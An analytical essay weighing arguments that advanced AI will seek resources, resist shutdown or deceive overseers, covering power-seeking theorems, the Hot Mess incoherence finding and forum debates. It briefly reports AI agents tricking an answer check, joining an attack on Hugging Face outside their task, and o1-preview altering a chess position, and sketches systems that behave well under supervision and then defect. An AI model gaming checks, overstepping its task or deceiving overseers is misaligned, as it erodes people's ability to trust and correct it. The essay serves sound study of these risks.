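Two thermostats are set to 20 degrees. One keeps the room at 17 every day, while the other alternates daily between 17 and 23. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first thermostat's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. In its experiments, this share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. On this evidence, failures on long tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

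When variance makes up a rising share of error, the systematic part may be growing or shrinking in absolute terms. If training cuts squared bias from 9 to 1 and variance from 1 to 0.5, both fall, but incoherence rises from 10% to 33%. Varied results can also come from a fixed goal. A weak chess player who always wants to win will lose in a different way each time, and OpenAI's agents tried many tricks to get past the same imagined check on their answers.

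The two studies are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes while pursuing the one it prefers. Neither measures how often a model takes an effective opportunity outside its task. OpenAI's evaluation after the Hugging Face attack came closer to measuring this. Its results varied with the model's software and instructions far more than they would if the model took every opportunity it got.

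## Which arguments about advanced AI need the strong sense

Some fears about advanced AI depend heavily on how steadily a system pursues its goal, while others hardly depend on it at all. People who call an advanced AI system an optimizer tend to draw four conclusions that rest on different premises: a badly chosen objective will give bad results, the system will seek resources, it will resist being shut down, and it will deceive people.

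### Four conclusions and their premises

A badly chosen objective gives bad results if the system reliably gets a high score and a high score doesn't match what people want. The thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor meets both conditions, since it keeps its reading near 20 degrees while the room stays near 16. This is only a nuisance in a living room, but in a greenhouse it could kill a crop of seedlings. The harm depends on what people connect the thermostat to, not on search, a world-model or a lasting goal.

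The argument that a system will seek resources needs more:

1. More resources would help it to score higher.
2. Its model covers those resources, and its action space includes a way to get them.
3. It compares actions by their predicted results, or has learned in some other way that getting resources pays.
4. Nothing else it aims at outweighs the gain.

Stockfish meets all four conditions for rooks. It fails the second for computer memory, although more memory would also improve its play.

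The argument about shutdown has a similar form:

1. The system would score lower if someone shut it down.
2. Its model covers the shutdown, and its action space includes a way to prevent or delay it.
3. It compares actions by their predicted results, or has learned that staying on pays.
4. It gives too little weight to the wishes of the people who want to shut it down.

PsyPost's *Autonomous machines* quotes Omohundro's point that an unplugged chess robot can't win any games. This establishes only the first premise, which is just as true of the chess engine on a laptop. The premise also depends on timing, because switching a system off on Saturday doesn't interfere with a task that ended on Friday.

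Deception differs from merely giving a false impression. The thermostat beside the lamp may display 20 degrees in a cold room, but it isn't deceiving anyone. For a system to deceive its overseers:

1. It must have an aim that they would try to change or block if they knew about it.
2. It must be able to predict what they will believe after it says or does various things.
3. It must expect a false belief to serve its aim better than a true one.
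4. It must give too little weight to honesty to reject the idea.

A poker program comes close to this within its game when it bets on a weak hand because its opponent may fold. The usual fear is about a system that behaves well under supervision for months, then pursues something else once people can no longer stop it. Such a system would have to keep the same aim throughout and recognize an opportunity unlike anything in its training.

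| Conclusion | Results | Feedback | Internal search | Reach of model and actions | Transfer to new situations | Constancy of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad objective gives bad results | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| It seeks resources outside its task | Needed | Usually | Usually | Must cover the resources and a way to get them | Usually | Strong enough to outweigh other aims |
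| It resists shutdown | Needed | Usually | Usually | Must cover the shutdown and a way to stop it | Usually | Must last beyond the moment of shutdown |
| It deceives its overseers for a long time | Needed | Needed | Needed | Must cover people's beliefs and reactions | Needed | Must last the whole time |

"Usually" allows for exceptions, such as the program that learns, from its record of wins, to clamp its plug in place. Even that program would learn to prevent only the kind of interruption it had already experienced.

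Thermostats and chess engines get good results, but neither does any of the last three things outside its task, so being an optimizer in the weak sense is not enough for those conclusions. Some writers have tried to reach them without assuming all of the strong sense.

### Shah's argument from robustness

In a comment on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah stated the case for worry without mentioning search or utility functions. He started from Flint's optimizing systems, which keep heading for a target in spite of disturbances, and added some definitions:

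- A *task* is an environment together with a set of target configurations, such as a workshop and all the arrangements of it that include a finished chair.
- An object *solves* the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target.
- Its *performance* is better the faster the system reaches the target and the more disturbances it can withstand.
- Its *generality* depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are, and how well it performs on them.

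Shah expects people to apply increasingly general AI systems to economically useful tasks. The systems will also withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to turn them off. People might then end up with systems that push strongly toward a target nobody wanted.

This argument treats switching off an AI as one more disturbance, like opening a window in a heated room. Ordinary software gives it some support. Many online services run under a supervising program that restarts them when they stop. Unless a programmer has set up the supervisor to recognize a deliberate stop, an operator who ends the service may find it running again a few seconds later. The restart mechanism is meant for crashes, but it also counteracts shutdown, without any search or model of people.

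But the operator can stop the supervisor first, and the supervisor will do nothing to prevent this. Protection against one kind of disturbance doesn't automatically extend to another. A house with two heaters stays warm if one breaks down, but a single switch at the fuse box can turn off both. Anyone who expects a system to withstand people determined to stop it needs a reason to think its robustness extends that far. The obvious reason is that the system can work out what might interrupt it and look for ways around that, but a system that can do this already has much of what the strong sense of "optimizer" requires.

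Shah also noticed that his definitions count accounting software as an optimizing AI, because the software and an accountant together reliably produce correct accounts. He suggested requiring the system to withstand changes in any human behaviour. That would exclude thermostats, chess engines and accounting software, which the accountant might stop using. But switching off a machine is human behaviour too, so resistance to shutdown would become part of the definition. Anyone who then claimed that advanced AI will be an optimizer would be assuming the conclusion that it will resist shutdown.

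Shah acknowledges that motivation is difficult to express in these terms. He says he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so someone who watched only his behaviour could not tell that he was able to. Likewise, an AI might be able to survive a shutdown attempt but choose not to.

### Power-seeking theorems

Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour gaining power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. Thorstad (2024) explains and criticizes them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

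The theorems concern a *Markov decision problem*, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and an *optimal* policy earns the highest total reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by averaging over the reward functions that one considers possible:

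> power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy can earn from s onward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns only what the agent can still achieve. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a pair of rooms, A and B, and move freely between them. The rewards for being off, in A and in B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, with all six orders equally likely. The off state has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. In the rooms, the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, which gives a power of 8/3, or about 2.7. Switching itself off is the best choice in only two of the six orders. If there were 99 rooms and rewards from 1 to 100, switching off would be best in only 1% of orders.

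Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if one state offers all the options of another plus some extra ones, it has more power than the other under most ways of rearranging the rewards. Actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal. Since these models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the future counts almost as much as the present, optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

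The theorems don't require internal search, because an optimal policy could be a long table of states and actions. But they do assume other parts of the strong sense, namely that the decision problem includes the off state and a way to avoid it, and that an optimal policy serves the same rewards in every state. A chess engine's states are board positions. Given the theorems, we would expect it to keep its options open on the board, as it generally does. They don't apply to whether it would avoid being unplugged, because that isn't a board position.

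Thorstad objects that the theorems prove much less than an argument for catastrophe requires. "Power" in the theorems only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that valued being off above everything else would gain power by shutting itself down. Even if an agent would avoid shutdown to keep its options open, one still needs to show that it would disempower humanity for the same reason.

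Thorstad also questions the counting. An agent that knows its rewards has only one of the six orders, so the other five matter only if its designers or its training could easily have given it one of them. He imagines someone who meets an old woman and can help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values of these acts favour one of the harmful ones, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

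He then proposes replacing the off state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the example with two rooms had three such states instead of one off state, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in three-fifths of the orders. By the same counting, most agents would now go there voluntarily. A defender of the theorems could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then counting states no longer shows what the agent will do. If the defender instead accepts that the agent would enter Dreamland, people have an easy way to make the agent harmless.

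This is a good objection to arguments that count possible rewards. It is weaker against Omohundro's argument, because he starts with a particular goal and works out what would serve it. A machine whose only goal is to win chess games would gain nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad has two further objections to how the theorems represent agents. The theorems use a simple scheme of states and rewards to model an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, which leaves out any sophisticated reasoning for and against shutdown. They also leave open what an agent with some moral understanding would do, and he points out that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. He grants that an agent may understand morality without being motivated to act on it. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to take that possibility seriously, since most of the agents on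 the message board joined in even though they knew it was outside their task.

### Whether most plans that work gather power

In 2022, the forum writer Raemon published *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrase of a conversation with John Wentworth. Wentworth's argument is about plans, whoever or whatever makes them:

1. Imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work.
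2. Most possible plans fail. Most of those that might work involve gathering resources and choosing actions by their consequences, because this helps with almost anything difficult.
3. Human values are complicated, so it takes far more information to specify a way of gathering resources that respects them than one that doesn't. Most plans that might work are therefore harmful.
4. An *oracle*, a program that only answers questions, would thus probably suggest a harmful plan, even if it had no goal of its own.

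If this is right, a search over plans could be dangerous even if the system running it has no lasting goal. But the search would still have to cover a wide range of plans, including ones that involve money, laboratories and people.

One commenter objected that "most plans" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to count plans. For each plan that says to build a powerful planner and let it cure cancer, there is a longer one that lists everything the planner would have done. The commenter suggested reading Wentworth's claim as one about most *simple* plans. Measurements of optimization power also depend on a choice of how to count.

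Another commenter argued that the form of the answer matters. Suppose the search must produce a chemical mixture to inject into a cancer patient. A mixture of tiny robots that seized power and then researched a cure would technically qualify, but it would be far more complicated than a drug. A bad search would be more likely to find something that killed the patient along with the cancer than to find those robots. If the answer is a computer program to run on a server, the program would need to gain considerable power just to treat a patient, so seizing more would be a smaller step.

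A third commenter proposed an exhaustive search through arrangements of 100 atoms, perfectly simulating each one in a vacuum. This could solve difficult problems in chemistry. It might turn up a drug that made people careless about AI, but nothing in the search would favor that drug, because the simulation would contain no people.

Participants also disagreed about whether the rarity of good plans matters. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in 100 is good, and about 33 bits if one in 10 billion is. One participant saw no fundamental difference between the two cases and suggested training a network to imitate people's judgments, then using it to guide the search. Another replied that if one plan in 100 million is good and judging each takes ten hours, people would need about 100,000 years to find a good one. The first participant answered that people can also say which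 of two bad plans is better. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by comparing its attempts.

Any such check will make mistakes. Suppose it approves one in every million harmful plans. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, it will approve 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰, it will approve 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for every good one. More checks would help, but less if they tend to miss the same harmful plans. The argument therefore depends heavily on a ratio that nobody knows how to measure for cancer cures.

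### Why an oracle may need feedback

The researcher Nate Soares added that plans for hard tasks are often too large to write down in advance. A complete research plan would have to cover what to do after every possible result of every experiment, including results that changed how the researchers thought about the problem. He expected an oracle to find no plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running some other reasoning system, or ask for new observations before giving each step. In the last two cases, people would still have to ensure the safety of a system that reasons as events unfold. Soares said that curing cancer might not require such a system, because an enormous amount of rapid trial and error might be enough.

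Other participants applied the idea to chess, asking whether a superintelligence could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. One approach was to find a line where his replies were predictable enough for the book to list the beginner's moves in advance. A participant found an opening in which Black's six replies had estimated probabilities between 55% and 100%, but the chance of getting all six was 20%. Even if each reply were 98% predictable, a game would follow a 40-move line only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). The advocate of this approach gave it up, but whether a perfect book could teach chess much faster remained open.

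One commenter asked why, in Soares's argument, observations can change the plan but never the goal. A person who spends five minutes cleaning a kitchen acts much like a machine for cleaning kitchens, but someone who spends months looking for a new job may want something quite different by the end. Some people become vegan at 31, and it would be strange to say their goal had always been to eat meat until that age. The commenter thought an AI produced by training might also have goals that change, though the human example is only weak evidence of this. If so, arguments that need a constant goal would be weakest for the longest tasks, where planning also matters most.

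### Ngo's test

Ngo replied to the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and asking whether the argument still worked:

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | It clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | It very likely fails |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers | He guesses that it fails |
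| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem, that is, get AI to do what people want | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | He grants, for the sake of argument, that it works |

The argument has the same structure in every row, so a difference between the tasks must explain why it fails for chess. It isn't enough to say that a human would need to plan and act with great independence to cure cancer. Humans are poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. Ngo asked why a system with less agency than a human couldn't also beat humans at curing cancer.

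One commenter answered that a task's safety depends mostly on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, and founding a company is difficult and involves the world throughout. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. Another commenter thought the danger begins when a system becomes able to think of betraying people. On this view, a program that only traded shares might build a billion-dollar company safely, but one that had to develop a product and outwit established competitors would be close to realizing that it could outwit people in general.

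Others replied that playing chess is safe only for a program that knows nothing else. They argued that someone told to beat a strong player would get a copy of Stockfish rather than study chess, and that a capable general system might go further and gather resources or eliminate its opponents. One participant imagined an oracle that advised its user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realize that someone knew about his affair and would lose on purpose. In 2025, o1-preview altered the stored position in a chess game it was losing.

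Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would do undesirable things if asked to play chess, but said the same was true of almost any task. He asked how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would need to be. He hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky doubts this because he thinks intelligence and agency are very closely linked. Ngo is less sure of that link, because evolution selected humans strongly for agency and training may not do the same to machines.

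Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, yet searching deeper gives it no reason to stop people from unplugging it. Its isolation from the wider world explains this better than the ease of chess does. One commenter claimed that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer rewarded only for beating a grandmaster would fortify its servers and drug its opponent. That might be true of a general planner, but not of a system that models only a chessboard. Under another commenter's more useful test, people must be able to fully state their goal within the environment the system models and keep the system from inferring that a larger environment exists. If they can't, they would have to check that its proposed actions are harmless, as they can with a chess move or a step in a proof.

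### What AI mathematics shows

Mathematical results from 2026 bear on the Riemann hypothesis row of Ngo's table. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model, found a proof in an area of number theory that goes back to a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had since approached the area by translating it into probability. The model's proof skipped this step and used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. One commentator compared it to a new line in a well-studied chess opening that people had overlooked because of taste and convention. When the consultancy Arb Research tried to replicate the result, the model succeeded in eight of ten attempts.

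This supports Ngo's guess about mathematics, although the Riemann hypothesis is much harder and still unproved. It is also better evidence than a chess engine's record, because GPT-5.4 Pro learned from text about people, companies and computers as well as mathematics. A narrow model of the world therefore can't explain why it simply wrote a proof. A more likely explanation is that it could solve the problem directly.

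The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also general systems, but many of their tasks were impossible as instructed, and they could get around their isolation. A general system might behave differently on a mathematical problem that was too hard for it, especially if it had access to other computers and its training had rewarded persistence. Difficulty therefore matters for general systems, because it can make working on the problem directly less promising than acting on the outside world.

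The proof example is little help with the rows on companies and cancer. Mathematicians can check a proof without letting the system that wrote it do anything in the world, but developing a new drug requires laboratories, patients and money. A system might only suggest molecules and leave the rest to people, or it might manage the whole project. Its danger would depend greatly on which job people gave it.

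### Whether a chess engine wants to win

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that sufficiently intelligent AI will develop lasting goals that have little to do with what people trained it for and that conflict with human survival. According to Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they accept in one chapter that AI has no desires of its own but argue that people can still reason about it as though it did. In the same way, one can say that a chess engine acts as if it wants to win.

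This is much like Dennett's intentional stance, and it predicts the engine's moves well. Some readers still object to the word "want". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Review Part 1*, a personal blog post, calls it a sleight of hand to say that mapping software wants to reach the destination someone typed in. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, observes that people have only known intelligences that evolved biologically, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence.

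It is harmless to describe the engine's play as *wanting*. The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares accepts that label and focuses on how far the behaviour extends. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an online post, points out that many different utility functions look like trying to win as long as the only options are legal moves. Few of them would still look like that in the real world. For example, one objective might give a point for checkmate in the program's record of the board, and another for winning the actual game, even if that meant stopping someone from tipping over the table. Both would lead to the same legal moves, so training on games played with legal moves does not favour the second. It slightly favours the first, because any part of a network that keeps track of tables and people is not available for chess.

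A commenter on that post answered that nobody is claiming Stockfish will become a superintelligence. The worry is about systems that people don't train on a narrow task. Suppose a company took a model trained on most of what people have written, gave it access to computers, and trained it relentlessly never to lose at chess. The model could then tamper with the game, and the training would reward tampering whenever it worked and went undetected. The model could learn an objective that extended beyond the chess game.

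That answer is right, but it means the chess engine can't support the book's main claim. Whether a general system would also appear to want its own survival depends on its training and on what it can affect, and the evidence for this has to come from general systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a conflict between humanity and superintelligence to a person playing a modern chess program, a contest that is never close. The comparison helps readers imagine how one-sided such a conflict might be. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent and a perfect model of the rules, and a machine in conflict with humanity might start with neither.

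### The same objection to "intelligence"

"Optimizer" isn't the only word in these arguments that may change its meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this objection about "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
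2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals, a claim that Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*.

Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which lets humans step back from a problem and consider it in a wider frame. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. A chess engine has instrumental intelligence within its game but doesn't evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. A system intelligent enough to escape human control could presumably evaluate whether its own goals are worthwhile. If the two premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Thorstad cites their paper for a similar complaint, that many arguments portray AI agents as both very wise and very foolish.

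One can repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. The second premise is then that a system could examine its goals, understand every objection to them, and keep them. People sometimes do this. For example, a tobacco executive can fully understand the moral case against selling cigarettes and go on selling them. The argument also needs only some combinations of intelligence and goals to be possible, provided they are dangerous and people might build them. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the post in which the two philosophers invited criticism of their paper, already states the thesis more cautiously, with "more or less any" in place of "any". The philosophers don't claim that AI poses no existential risk, and they accept that there may be a sound argument they haven't considered.

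The repair makes the argument valid, but someone still has to show that reflection would leave a dangerous goal in place.
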